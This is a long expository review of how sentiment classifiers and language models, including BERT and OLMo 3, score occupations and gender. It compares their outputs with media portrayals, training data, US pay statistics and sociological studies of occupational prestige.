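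One could test this by pretraining BERT again on text with a different balance of men and women, training each version on SST-2 and comparing the gender gaps. The computing time needed used to be a serious obstacle. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that small models similar to BERT develop biases in much the same way, and uses them to study the effect of gender imbalance in the pretraining text. Using these small models cuts the computing time from more than 500 GPU hours to fewer than 30.

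### How film and television dialogue treats jobs

If models pick up attitudes to jobs from text, the text should contain those attitudes. Baruah, Somandepalli and Narayanan (2021), in *Representation of professions in entertainment media*, searched the English subtitles of about 136,000 films, television episodes and other titles from 1950 to 2017. They found 3.66 million mentions of 4,073 professions and used a classifier to label the sentiment towards the person with the job as positive, negative or neutral. They scored each profession by the share of its non-neutral mentions that were positive.

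Architects and engineers had the highest share of positive mentions and sales workers the lowest. The top ten of 23 occupational groups included engineering, computing, science and health care. The bottom ten included cleaning, production, farming and construction. Baruah and colleagues describe manual work as generally attracting negative sentiment, but this is true only by comparison, because every group had more positive than negative mentions. They add in *Representation of professions in entertainment media* that media stories may simply lean towards the positive.

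Several of these results resemble BERT's ranking of the 20 jobs. BERT scored scientists and dancers near the top. In the subtitles, science also ranks high, and more than four-fifths of opinions about dancers are positive. Tailors, in BERT's bottom three, belong to the low-ranking production group.

The subtitle classifier was itself a version of BERT, which makes the resemblance weaker evidence. If BERT already associated scientists with praise, the classifier might have labelled ambiguous lines about scientists as praise. Baruah and colleagues sensibly tested the classifier on professions that were not in its training examples, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time. But that figure covers only 11 professions and does not rule out errors that consistently favour some jobs.

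Older studies avoid this problem because people did the coding, and their findings are more mixed. Baruah and colleagues cite one of 670 nurses and 466 physicians in novels, films and television series, which found that the nurses were less central to the plot and were portrayed as less intelligent and less rational. Another found that most physicians in 131 films were portrayed as greedy and uncaring. Health practitioners as a group were nevertheless portrayed favourably in the subtitles. Because media portrayals of a job vary, a model has no single reputation to learn from them.

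The subtitle study also did not compare sentiment towards women and men in the same job, so it can help explain why scientists outscore tailors but not why BERT scored male flight attendants above female ones.

### From web text to a language model

The link between jobs and gender is easier to trace, at least for models whose developers publish the training data. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 7B, an open language model, and Dolma, the collection of about three trillion words and word fragments its developers drew on to train it. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation.

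Only 28 of the 220 occupations occurred more often with female words. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8 per cent. Construction jobs averaged 37 percentage points from an even split, while health-care support jobs averaged only 1 point. Thaler and colleagues point out that female-dominated fields look balanced here because women are scarce in the text overall. They also cite a finding that fewer than 18 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, which matters for BERT because Wikipedia was a large part of its pretraining text.

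They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the nurse" and counted the gendered words in its continuations. For each occupation, the female share of these words closely followed the share in Dolma but was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. The exact wording of the openings made little difference.

Thaler and colleagues call this amplification, but the model mostly shifted towards men in general, which is not quite the same as exaggerating stereotypes. The female share also fell in health care, office work and personal care, and it rose only in cleaning. Further training on instructions and human preferences reversed the shift. Gadhia and colleagues found the opposite tendency in OLMo 3, a later model from the same developers. Even before any such further training, it overrepresented women relative to their real share in nearly all of 84 occupations.

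These experiments support one part of the explanation for BERT's scores, that pretraining can teach a model to associate jobs with genders, but they did not measure sentiment. For that association to lower the scores of female flight attendants, a classifier would also have to attach a positive or negative value to the match between a person's gender and their job. Thaler and colleagues' results provide no evidence on whether BERT does this.

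### No neutral examples, and the wrong kind of text

Weak associations like these have little effect on a real review. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding which features a text classifier relies on, lists the ten most important ones for SST-2. Nine are groups of opinion words such as "terrific", "awful" and "enjoyable", and the tenth is a group of phrases such as "not enough" and "too much". A neutral sentence about a job contains none of these, so the model's associations with words such as "nurse" or "woman" determine the score.

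An error in one word's weight changes the score of a neutral sentence much more than that of a clearly favourable review. Suppose a model's weight for "nurse" is wrong by 0.5 in either direction. In a favourable review where the total should be 4, the score is still between 0.97 and 0.99. In a job sentence where the total should be 0.1, it can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.65. Training reduces errors on reviews, where the wrong weight barely changes the score, so it does little to correct the weight. Neutral examples could have corrected it, but SST-2 has none.

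Larger models can give scores much further from the middle. BERT's average score of 0.99 for scientists corresponds to a z₊ − z₋ of about 4.6, which would suit an enthusiastic review. Language Log reports that Hugging Face's classifier scored "Let's go eat babies" at 0.972. A score near 1 for a sentence unlike a review is poor evidence that the model has learned a favourable attitude from people.

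Neutral training examples may help more if they are whole sentences rather than single words. ConceptNet's tutorial describes adding 800 neutral words to the training list, with results "not much different" from before. The people who labelled subtitles for Baruah and colleagues judged whole sentences that mentioned a job, and 48 per cent of the labels in the final set were neutral. "You're going to be a lousy architect" counts as neutral in that scheme because the person is not an architect yet. Such examples teach a classifier that a sentence can name a job without expressing an opinion of anyone who does it, a distinction it must make to score the sentences in the 2019 test correctly.

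Training on film reviews is a separate problem, and adding neutral examples from the same reviews would not remove it. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) looks for words that matter unusually much in one kind of text. It compares the words that matter most to a model trained on SST-2 when it scores film reviews with those that matter most when it scores Yelp's reviews of businesses. Three people judge whether each suspect word really determines the sentiment. A further test for jobs would be to train the three classifiers from 2019 on business reviews and score the same 800 sentences. Secretaries should lose their advantage in the two simpler models, since business reviews are unlikely to praise the film. Bad films about truck drivers could not explain the result if truck drivers still came last.

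## Do other classifiers and language models treat jobs the same way?

The 2019 results come from three classifiers and one kind of sentence. Since then, researchers have put job names into real reviews and scored stories that language models wrote about workers. Jobs affect the score in these tests too. Gender usually has a smaller effect, which often favours women.

### Paired sentences in other classifiers

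Much of this work builds on the paired sentences of Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who tested 219 entries to a 2018 competition for analysing tweets. The fifty teams learned only afterwards that some of the test data checked for bias. Each entry estimated the strength of a feeling on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 46 entries that estimated anger, 21 gave significantly higher scores to sentences about women, 13 gave higher scores to sentences about men, and 12 showed no significant difference. The differences were mostly small, averaging less than 0.02 in the entries that scored either gender higher. None of the sentences mentioned a job, so the test is relevant here mainly because it shows how easily systems built for the same task can differ in their treatment of gender, as the three classifiers did in 2019.

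In *BiasFinder*, Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested whether changing the job named in a text changes the label a classifier gives it. Their program searches real texts for a job name, removes any adjective in front of it (to avoid phrases like "race car secretary") and makes 79 versions of the text, each with a different job. They applied it to film reviews and tweets, training five models from the BERT family on each kind of text, for a total of ten classifiers. Whenever two versions of a text got different labels, the program counted the pair as evidence of bias.

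The program counted 723,416 pairs in the film reviews where changing the job changed the label, compared with 42,349 where changing the person's gender did. The job total is 17 times as large, but this doesn't show that jobs matter more than gender, because the program had far more job pairs to try. With 79 jobs, each of the 14,319 texts yields 3,081 pairs. The program probably counted every pair twice, once in each order, because all ten published job totals are even numbers. If so, changing the job changed the label in only 0.16 per cent of the film-review pairs and 1.5 per cent of the tweet pairs. The paper does not give the number of possible gender pairs, but a rough estimate from the number of versions of each text puts the gender figures at no more than 0.4 and 4.4 per cent.

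The low rates are not surprising, since the opinions in a real review usually outweigh a job title.

Some of the label changes may also be unrelated to attitudes to jobs. One altered review calls an actor "secretary of the tour car", where the original had "driver". Two native speakers rated the job versions 1.77 out of 3 for fluency, against 2.61 for the gender versions. Asyrofi and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary errors may account for some of the pairs. On film reviews, the two least accurate classifiers produced the most pairs. On tweets, the most accurate classifier did, though from only 202 texts. The researchers did not rank the jobs, so their results can't show whether the classifiers preferred men's jobs or women's jobs.

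In *Bias Beyond English* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues extended the paired sentences to Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German. They trained classifiers to predict the 1 to 5 rating of Amazon reviews, and compared a bag-of-words model with models built on BERT. They trained each BERT model five times and used the majority vote to reduce the effect of random initialization. The bag-of-words models had the largest gender gaps in every language. Pretraining on general text reduced the gaps overall, so it does not always add bias, though it may have in 2019.

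Many of the gaps were against men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that a classifier can associate men with violence and aggression as well as with competence, so a stereotype about men can lower their scores. A test that checks only whether women score lower would miss these gaps.

They did not include occupations, which would have been harder to test in some of these languages. A Spanish speaker calls a female nurse "enfermera" and a male nurse "enfermero", so changing the gender also changes the name of the job. If one form is more common in the training data, the classifier may have learned more about it, and the gap between the two sentences' scores would partly reflect that.

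All of these classifiers learned from texts with sentiment labels or ratings. Many users now ask a general language model to label sentiment instead, as Burnham did with tweets about politicians and Karakaş and Şimşek did with shopping reviews. Neither study tested sentences about jobs. A language model that can answer "neutral" might give every job in the 2019 test the same label, but this is worth checking because language models did poorly on neutral Turkish reviews.

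### Bakers and accountants

Language models can also write more positively about some jobs than others. For *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, the opening "My friend is a/an [occupation], and we...". They generated 1,000 continuations for "baker" and 1,000 for "accountant", and Google's sentiment service scored the ones about bakers as more positive.

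To compare two sets of 1,000 scores, Huang and colleagues used the Wasserstein-1 distance:

W₁ = average over τ from 0 to 1 of |P(S > τ) − P(S′ > τ)|

Here S is the score of a random continuation for one job, S′ is the score for the other job, and τ is a threshold. Suppose 60 per cent of the baker continuations and 45 per cent of the accountant continuations score above 0.7. The difference at that threshold is 0.15. The distance is the average of such differences over every threshold from 0 to 1, and it was 0.13 for bakers and accountants.

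The two average scores differ by at most 0.13, because the distance is never smaller than the difference between the averages. It can be larger because it also depends on how spread out the scores are. If every continuation for one job scores 0.5, while half of those for another score 0 and half score 1, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.5. Chance also produces a small distance. If the scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two batches of 1,000 continuations for the same job would typically be about 0.014 apart, so 0.13 is much too large to be due to chance.

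The cause of the difference is harder to identify, because the word "accountant" may itself affect the classifier's score. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated their main measurements with two other classifiers. One was a BERT model trained on film reviews. The other only counts positive and negative opinion words. This makes it a useful check, because a job title cannot affect its score, although it agreed less well with human ratings than BERT did (a correlation of 0.67, against 0.79).

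They also asked people to rate 50 continuations about designers and 50 about accountants, written by a model they had trained on news articles. The ratings for the two jobs were 0.333 apart. The exact figure is uncertain with so few continuations, but it shows that differences between jobs can exist in the writing itself.

A difference in the writing may come from the subject matter of a job rather than from an attitude to the people who do it. In the paper's sample continuations, the friend who is a baker makes cookies and cake, and the friend who is an accountant discusses tax. Tax is a less cheerful subject than cake, so text about an accountant can sound less positive even if the writer admires accountants.

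The test covers 29 jobs and ten openings. Huang and colleagues combined the results from all ten openings into an average distance between jobs. This average measures only the size of the differences, so it cannot show whether women's jobs came out better or worse. Two of the openings are about "my wife" and "my husband" getting a new job, and otherwise differ only in the pronoun. Comparing these two job by job would have shown whether the model wrote more cheerfully about a wife who became a nurse than about a husband who did. Huang and colleagues then developed training methods that reduce the average distance.

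*BOLD* (2021), a larger collection of openings for testing language models, has 10,195 about professions, in 18 groups. It measured whether the model's continuation of each was about a man or a woman, and continuations about health care were about women more often than those about other fields. It is an early test of gender typing in generated text, but it did not score the professions for sentiment, so a model could do badly on it while writing equally warmly about every job.

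### Stories about fifteen workers

Gadhia and colleagues measured both. They used OLMo 3, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, because its developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. The first copy, the base model, had only learned to continue general text. Three further stages, together called post-training, turned it into a chatbot:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained it on about 2.1 million examples of instructions and responses.
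- Direct preference optimization trained it on pairs of responses to favour the preferred one.
- Reinforcement learning rewarded it on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The researchers asked four copies of the model for short stories about workers in 15 jobs. Each request stated whether the worker had been to university, and asked for the person's skills, background, hopes, daily life and difficulties. Half of the requests also stated the worker's gender. The researchers ran each copy at four levels of randomness, which produced 19,200 stories in total.

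They scored each story sentence by sentence. For sentiment, they used the classifier SiEBERT to label each sentence positive (+1) or negative (−1), then averaged these values to get the story's score. For regard, they used a later version of Sheng and colleagues' classifier and subtracted the probability of negative regard from that of positive regard.

The table compares each job with artists, in standard deviations, using the stories with a stated gender. The last column instead uses the other stories to show the odds that the worker was a woman, relative to the odds for an artist. Jobs are listed from the highest to the lowest odds.

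| Job | Regard | Sentiment | Odds of a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | +0.13 | +0.31 | 8.21 |
| Nurse | +0.86 | +0.30 | 7.40 |
| Teacher | +1.20 | +0.28 | 2.29 |
| Doctor | +0.76 | +0.36 | 1.10 |
| Artist | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gardener | +0.34 | +0.48 | 0.89 |
| Scientist | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.84 |
| Professor | +0.98 | +0.23 | 0.63 |
| Author | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.42 |
| Chef | +0.14 | +0.63 | 0.38 |
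| Engineer | +0.29 | +0.22 | 0.23 |
| Entrepreneur | −0.04 | +0.51 | 0.19 |
| Programmer | −0.14 | +0.27 | 0.14 |
| Mechanic | −0.95 | −0.05 | 0.016 |
| Carpenter | −0.09 | +0.11 | 0.006 |

Regard varied much more between jobs than sentiment did. Teachers and mechanics were 2.15 standard deviations apart in regard, whereas the largest difference in sentiment, between chefs and mechanics, was 0.68. The two measures also ranked the 15 jobs differently, with a rank correlation of only 0.43. Chefs ranked first for sentiment but eighth for regard, and professors ranked tenth for sentiment but second for regard.

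The published figures also make it possible to check whether scores fall as jobs become more female-typed, a check that was missing in 2019. In these stories they did not fall. The rank correlation between regard and the odds of a woman is 0.70, so jobs the model associated with women tended to get higher regard. For sentiment the correlation is 0.31, but with only 15 jobs it would have to reach about 0.52 to be distinguishable from chance. The main exception is the secretary, the most female-typed job, whose regard was barely higher than the artist's.

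This is evidence against a general penalty for women's work in OLMo 3's stories, but it does not show that jobs get higher regard because they are associated with women. Nurses and teachers help people, and a story about helping people will probably get high regard whoever does it. The sample is also small, and Gadhia and colleagues chose the jobs partly by how often the base model had made the worker a woman.

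The sentiment ranking partly resembles BERT's from 2019, as scientists and chefs are the top two jobs in both. Both kinds of text may describe these jobs favourably. But SiEBERT is built on RoBERTa, which is closely related to BERT, so both classifiers may instead give higher scores to the words "scientist" and "chef" themselves. Replacing every job title with "worker" before scoring would help separate the two explanations.

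Stories about people who had been to university scored 0.48 standard deviations higher for sentiment and 0.54 higher for regard than stories about people in the same jobs who had not. However, half of the stories about doctors and professors are about someone who never attended university, and a model can hardly write a realistic story about such a person.

### How the gap between women and men changed

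In the base model, women scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than men on regard, and the gender gap in sentiment was close to zero. Post-training lowered both scores for both genders, but less for women. Adding the published changes to the base model's gaps gives the following figures for stories with a stated gender. A positive number means women scored higher.

| Copy of the model | Sentiment gap | Regard gap |
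|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.04 | +0.20 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.51 | +0.25 |
| After preference optimization | +0.40 | +0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | +0.44 | +0.37 |

The change in the sentiment gap was statistically significant at every stage. For regard, only the change after preference optimization was.

The larger gender gaps in the final model make gender matter more relative to job. The spread in regard between jobs is ten times the gender gap in the base model, but only about six times the gap in the final model. For sentiment, the spread between jobs is only about one and a half times the final model's gender gap. These ratios are approximate because the job figures are averages over all four copies. Gender therefore has little influence on the base model's stories, but a fairly large influence on the sentiment of the final model's stories.

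Post-training may not be the only cause. A base model cannot follow instructions, so Gadhia and colleagues gave it a differently worded request that ended with the opening of a story. Both the training and the wording therefore changed between the base model and the next copy. The wording could explain the new gap only if it affected stories about women and men differently, which is possible but less likely than an effect of training. The last three copies all received the same wording, and the sentiment gap hardly changed among them.

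The gap also depended on whether the request stated the gender. When it did not, the base model's stories about women were 0.18 standard deviations more positive than its stories about men, while the final model's were 0.23 less positive. A simple preference for women would not produce this reversal. An explicit mention of a woman may prompt the model to write something encouraging, perhaps because its post-training examples discouraged negative remarks about women, but Gadhia and colleagues did not test this.

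Their analysis also leaves out the combination of gender and job. Their equation for a score has the form

score = constant + gender + stage + gender × stage + job + education + randomness

The term "gender × stage" lets the gap between women and men change during training, but no term lets it vary by job. The results therefore can't show whether the model wrote less favourably about female mechanics or male nurses, which is the comparison needed to test for an occupational stereotype. Adding a "gender × job" term could test this with the existing stories, since there are 320 about women and 320 about men in every job.

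### Which gender the model assigns

When the request left the gender open, post-training made the worker more likely to be a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after preference optimization and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If half of the base model's workers in a job were women, the odds would be 1, and multiplying them by 3.14 would raise the share of women to 76 per cent.

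The differences between jobs were far larger than the effect of training. If 60 per cent of artists were women (odds of 1.5), the odds ratios in the table would imply that 92 per cent of secretaries and fewer than 1 per cent of carpenters were women. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that post-training added women across the range of jobs while the base model's stereotypes persisted. Each stage also widened the model's surplus of women over their real share of the workforce, except in the most male-dominated jobs.

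A university education also doubled the odds that the person was a woman. The researchers searched the supervised fine-tuning data for the cause of the overall shift, and found that female words such as "she" and "mother" occurred 7.7 per cent more often than male ones. They consider this difference far too small to explain the shift. Mentions of the 15 jobs in the same data were mostly male, which should have pushed the model towards men.

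These figures rely on another language model to identify the worker's gender. When Gadhia and colleagues tested it on the stories with a stated gender, its answer matched that gender in 90.5 per cent of them and was the opposite gender in 5.5 per cent. Some of the mismatches may be stories in which OLMo 3 ignored the request. If the labelling model relies on stereotypes when a story has few clues, it will overstate how often carpenters are male, but errors at this rate could not explain the whole difference between carpenters and secretaries.

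OLMo 3 linked carpentry with men very strongly, which is the clearest evidence of an occupational gender stereotype in any of the tests of generated text. Its stories about carpenters were still about as positive as those about artists, so a model can strongly associate a job with a gender without writing negatively about the job.

### Competence inside the model

A model might also hold a stereotype that never reaches its output. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for one in three chatbots, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and one from Meta's Llama 3 family. Such a model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The researchers recorded the activations for sentences from experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and for sentences from beginners. They averaged each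 set and subtracted the beginner average from the expert average, which gave a direction e in the space of activations. The expertise score of a new text with activations h is then

E = h·e / |e|

It measures how far h lies in the expert direction.

Fuentes and Mueller first checked that this direction influences what the model does. When they added a multiple of e to the activations, the answers became harder to read, with longer words and sentences. In a hiring test, the smaller Gemma model normally recommended 49.6 per cent of candidates. The figure rose to 74.6 per cent when they shifted the activations towards expertise and fell to 24.8 per cent in the opposite direction.

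They then took 2,000 questions that people in 20 common occupations might ask, and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." According to the abstract, gender, race and socioeconomic status all affect how the model represents the user's expertise, even where its output shows no difference. The detailed results are weaker for gender, and the caption to the main figure reports no significant differences by gender or race. Socioeconomic status had a more visible effect, including on how complex the answers were.

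Opposite gaps in different occupations could still cancel out in that average. Fuentes and Mueller report gender differences within particular occupations that vary widely between occupations and between models. Either occupational stereotypes or random variation across 60 combinations of model and occupation would produce this pattern. Telling them apart would require checking whether the differences follow the gender associated with each job and whether they recur with other wordings.

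The hiring test has a similar mismatch. It used 111 résumés for an information technology job, each in four versions with names that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman or a White man. According to the main text, the internal signals differed between groups but the hiring rates did not. In the appendix, neither differed significantly. In the smaller Gemma model, men's expertise scores averaged about 0.14 higher than women's, when most candidates scored close to 35. In the other two models, women scored very slightly higher.

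These results don't rule out a small bias. For the smaller Gemma model, the margin of error on each group's hiring rate is about 9 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a difference of 3 or 4 points. Because all four groups had the same 111 résumés, comparing the versions of each résumé directly would remove the variation between candidates and make a small difference easier to detect.

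## How do people rate these jobs, and do they rate women's jobs lower?

Scientists were at or near the top in BERT's 2019 ranking and for sentiment in OLMo 3's stories. Truck drivers came last in BERT's ranking, and mechanics came last in OLMo 3's stories. People also think more highly of some jobs than of others, so a model could have learned such an order from what they write. Testing this requires knowing how people rate the jobs. Their ratings depend a good deal on whether they are asked about a job's standing, how good or powerful it seems, or how much pay it deserves, and women's jobs do better on some of these questions than on others.

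### Female share and pay

The table covers eight jobs from the model tests. The shares of women come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, and the earnings come from the bureau's companion table of median weekly pay for full-time employees. Both are for 2025.

| Job | Women in the job | Weekly earnings | Women's earnings as a share of men's |
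|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 91.9% | $960 | 72% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | $1,563 | 80% |
| Teacher | 79.2% | $1,275 | 91% |
| Flight attendant | 74.1% | $1,247 | not published |
| Scientist | 49.4% | $1,560 | 81% |
| Lawyer | 42.9% | $2,622 | 80% |
| Truck driver | 7.7% | $1,055 | 74% |
| Mechanic | 1.8% | $1,055 | not published |

These categories only loosely match the words in the test sentences. "Teacher" here means elementary and middle school teachers, "scientist" covers all life, physical and social science occupations, and "truck driver" includes delivery drivers who also sell. "Secretary" leaves out executive secretaries, who earn $1,423 a week, almost 50% more. A classifier can't determine from "This woman is a secretary" which kind she is.

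Across these eight jobs, pay is almost unrelated to the share of workers who are women, with a rank correlation of 0.01. Nurses earned about 50% more than truck drivers, but this is weak evidence against a penalty for women's work because nursing requires much more schooling. Pay is an imperfect guide to BERT's ranking. Chefs, whom BERT ranked second of 20, earned $951 a week, about $100 less than truck drivers, whom it ranked last.

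Women earned less than men in all six jobs with published pay figures for both. The gap was widest for secretaries, who are mostly women, and truck drivers, who are mostly men, so whether a job is done mostly by men or by women does not alone explain the size of the gap.

Garnham and colleagues compared people's beliefs with mainly British statistics and found that people wrongly thought most barbers were men. In the United States, where barbers and hairdressers are counted separately, women make up only 17.7 per cent of barbers but 92.0 per cent of hairdressers. If the British figures combined the two jobs, people's beliefs about barbers may have been less mistaken than they seemed.

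### What happens when people rate male and female job titles

No official statistics cover prestige, so sociologists have to ask people about it. *What is a 'Good' Job?* (Valentino, 2019) uses ratings from the 2012 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, in which 1,001 people rated the "social standing" of jobs from 1 to 9. Because 860 jobs were too many for one person to rate, each respondent received one of twelve ballots with 90 jobs. Twenty jobs were on every ballot. Each of the others was on only one, so about 80 people rated it.

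Valentino's *How the "prestige penalty" keeps us from crossing gender lines* compared the average ratings of the few jobs that were on the list under both a male and a female title.

| Titles | Male title | Female title | Female minus male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, actress | 5.740 | 5.463 | −0.277 |
| Automobile repairman, repairwoman | 4.638 | 4.583 | −0.055 |
| Waiter, waitress | 3.579 | 3.556 | −0.023 |
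| Masseur, masseuse | 3.632 | 3.700 | +0.068 |

These are counterfactual pairs rated by people instead of a classifier, so they are the closest human equivalent of the 2019 test. As in that test, ratings differ far more between jobs than between genders. For example, people rate actors more than two points above waiters.

Valentino suggests that people lose status when they do a job typical of the other gender. Three of the four pairs fit this explanation, since most actors and car repairers are men and most massage workers are women. The waiter and waitress pair does not fit, because waitresses outnumber waiters but still rate very slightly lower.

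None of the differences is statistically significant. If individual ratings of a job had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two titles with 80 raters each would have to differ by about 0.46 points to reach significance, and the largest difference is 0.28. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, at least three of the four would fit Valentino's account 31 per cent of the time. Valentino expects most of the differences to hold up in larger samples, but these four pairs are weak evidence for that.

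BERT showed the opposite gaps, rating female pilots higher than male pilots and male flight attendants higher than female ones. It is hard to say whether this differs from human opinion, because the survey does not establish that people have a consistent preference in either direction.

### Do jobs with more women have lower prestige?

The other possibility is that people look down on women's jobs whoever does them. Under this devaluation hypothesis, work loses standing or pay because it is associated with women. The main support comes from several studies which found that occupations with more women pay less, even after allowing for differences between workers and between jobs. Many researchers assumed that prestige would follow the same pattern, but the evidence for this is mixed.

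Valentino's review of earlier research includes studies that found women's jobs had lower prestige, studies that found they had higher prestige, and studies that found no difference. In 1979, Paula England, the sociologist most closely associated with the devaluation hypothesis, found no difference. In 2009, Charlotta Magnusson found that the most prestigious jobs in Sweden had a mix of women and men.

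Valentino's own analysis found the reverse of the Swedish pattern. She compared jobs while holding constant their pay, their industry and the training they require. Both men's jobs and women's jobs then had higher prestige than mixed ones, which she calls a "segregation premium". This doesn't mean that nurses outrank lawyers. It means that nurses have more prestige than one would expect from a mixed job with the same pay, training and industry. (Pay may itself reflect devaluation, in which case holding it constant could hide part of a penalty.)

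Valentino had predicted this result from two ideas. One is benevolent sexism, an attitude that praises women for traditionally feminine work such as caring for others. People who hold it may admire nurses because nursing seems suited to women. The other comes from the sociologist Everett Hughes, who observed in 1945 that a woman doctor confused people who expected doctors to be men. Such confusion rarely arises in a job that is almost entirely male or female, and Valentino argues that people may rate the job higher because it meets their expectations.

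Men and women both gave this premium to both kinds of job, but each group gave more of it to its own gender's jobs.

Evidence from Spain suggests that women's jobs have lower prestige. *Occupational prestige and gender-occupational segregation*, by Garcia-Mainar, Montuenga and Garcia-Martin, combines a survey of Spanish employees from 2007 to 2010 with an existing prestige scale. For that scale, respondents had rated how highly they thought society valued each job compared with a salesperson's, which was set at 100, so a job they thought was valued twice as highly would get 200.

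Garcia-Mainar and colleagues controlled for worker and job characteristics, including working conditions, and found the highest prestige in occupations with 21 to 60 per cent women. Above 20 per cent, prestige fell steadily as the share of women rose. Occupations with fewer than 20 per cent women did not fit this pattern, so they describe their findings as partial support for devaluation.

Women's jobs also varied widely around their average. Teachers and nurses were above the 75th percentile of prestige, while cashiers were below the 30th and cleaners below the 10th. The most male-dominated occupations were much more alike, with almost all between 65 and 110 points. A sentiment test that used nurses and teachers to represent women's work would therefore give a very different impression from one that used cleaners and cashiers, neither of which appeared in the 2019 test.

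Spanish men's and women's jobs had about the same prestige on average, but they differed among people with the same level of education or income. Women's jobs had 3 to 12 points less prestige than those of men with the same level of education. Within each income bracket above the lowest, women's jobs had 7 to 20 points more prestige than men's. Women therefore tended to earn less than men whose jobs were equally prestigious.

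### Why the surveys disagree

The American and Spanish results are hard to reconcile, since mixed jobs have the lowest prestige in the American study and the highest in the Spanish one. The studies differ in method as well as country. Valentino analysed ratings of jobs, so a rare job could count as much as a common one. Garcia-Mainar and colleagues analysed a representative sample of employees, so common jobs such as cleaning counted for much more than rare ones. If common women's jobs have low prestige and rarer ones have high prestige, the two methods could give different answers even in the same country.

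The Spanish pattern also seems to be fading. García‐Mainar, García‐Ruiz and Montuenga (2025), in *Gender and Occupational Prestige*, compared 1991 with 2013 and found weaker evidence of devaluation in 2013. They attribute the change to rising prestige in some female-dominated occupations and to more women entering prestigious ones. The earlier Spanish analysis could not have detected the rise in prestige, because it applied a prestige scale published in 1996 to workers a decade or more later.

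Some studies may have found no effect because they tested only for a straight-line relationship. If prestige were 6 for jobs with no women, 5 for jobs that are half women and 6 for jobs with only women, the correlation between prestige and female share would be zero, even though prestige varies with female share. These studies could therefore have missed a segregation premium of the kind Valentino describes.

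Averaging over respondents can also hide a pattern. If men favour men's jobs and women favour women's jobs by the same amount, these preferences cancel out in the average. Garcia-Mainar and colleagues cite researchers who ran small experiments in the United States and Sweden and concluded that a prestige scale is really two scales, one for male workers and one for female workers. Most larger surveys have not found that ratings depend on the rater's gender.

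A more basic difficulty is that respondents can interpret "social standing" differently. One may think of how much good a job does, another of how much authority it carries. Valentino found that Americans in the survey ranked jobs in four distinct ways, depending on their social position. The average rating may therefore not reflect how anyone ranks jobs.

### Good jobs and powerful jobs

Affect control theory describes the feelings that people in a culture attach to social roles. Sociologists who use it measure these feelings on separate dimensions. Two of these dimensions are evaluation, which is how good, caring and warm something seems, and potency, which is how powerful, strong and competent it seems. A grandmother might rate high on evaluation and low on potency, and a gangster the reverse.

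Freeland and Harnois (2020), in *Bridging the Gender Wage Gap*, applied this distinction between goodness and power to jobs. They tested whether cultural beliefs about gender affect what an occupation pays by combining ratings of what occupations mean to people with data from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and from the US government's database of what each occupation involves. Measuring goodness and power separately matters because people commonly associate women with caring and men with assertiveness, so a women's job might seem better than a men's job but less powerful. If pay depends more on power than on goodness, people could admire an occupation without that admiration raising its wages.

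A split of this kind could also explain some of the disagreement about prestige. As a simplification, suppose that

prestige = a × evaluation + b × potency + other factors

where a and b are the weights that respondents give to each dimension. Take an invented pair of jobs with the same schooling, in which the woman's job rates one point higher on evaluation and one point lower on potency.

| Weight on evaluation (a) | Weight on potency (b) | Prestige of the woman's job minus the man's |
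|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The feelings about the two jobs are the same in every row, but a researcher with only the prestige scores would report that women's work has higher, equal, or lower prestige, depending on the respondents. Nobody has shown that the published disagreements arose this way, but the explanation is consistent with Valentino's finding that people rank jobs by different criteria.

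How good people think a job is does seem to affect its prestige, at least for some jobs. Valentino cites 1994 work by Neil MacKinnon and Tom Langford, who found that a job's moral reputation affected its prestige beyond what its pay and education would predict. This was true of a number of jobs with lower pay or education. Registered nurses, housekeepers, bakers, farmers and carpenters were rated relatively good, while bill collectors, taxi drivers and insurance agents were rated relatively bad. Some of the jobs rated good are held mostly by men, so a job's evaluation does not simply reflect how female it is.

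### What a sentiment score should be compared with

A sentiment score is closer to a rating of evaluation (how good something seems) than of potency (how powerful it seems) or prestige. The people who labelled the film-review data judged whether phrases were positive or negative. Prestige is a poor benchmark for sentiment because it also depends on authority, schooling and pay. A lawyer may have more prestige than a nurse but seem less warm.

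If people tend to see women's jobs as good but less powerful, a classifier that had learned these attitudes should often score women's jobs higher than men's. High scores for nurses and teachers would then not be evidence against devaluation, since a job can seem good and still be underpaid. Low scores for women's jobs would be somewhat surprising, and underpayment alone would not explain them.

The regard scores of OLMo 3's stories fit this expectation fairly well. Nurses and teachers score far above mechanics, and secretaries are again the main exception.

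The match between sentiment and evaluation is not exact, especially in a classifier trained on film reviews. Critics praise a "powerful" performance and complain about a "weak" script, so the model may learn to treat signs of strength as positive. That could help a scientist or a soldier and hurt a clerk, for reasons closer to potency than to goodness. To separate the two, researchers could collect evaluation and potency ratings for a long list of jobs and fit

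job score = c + d × evaluation + e × potency

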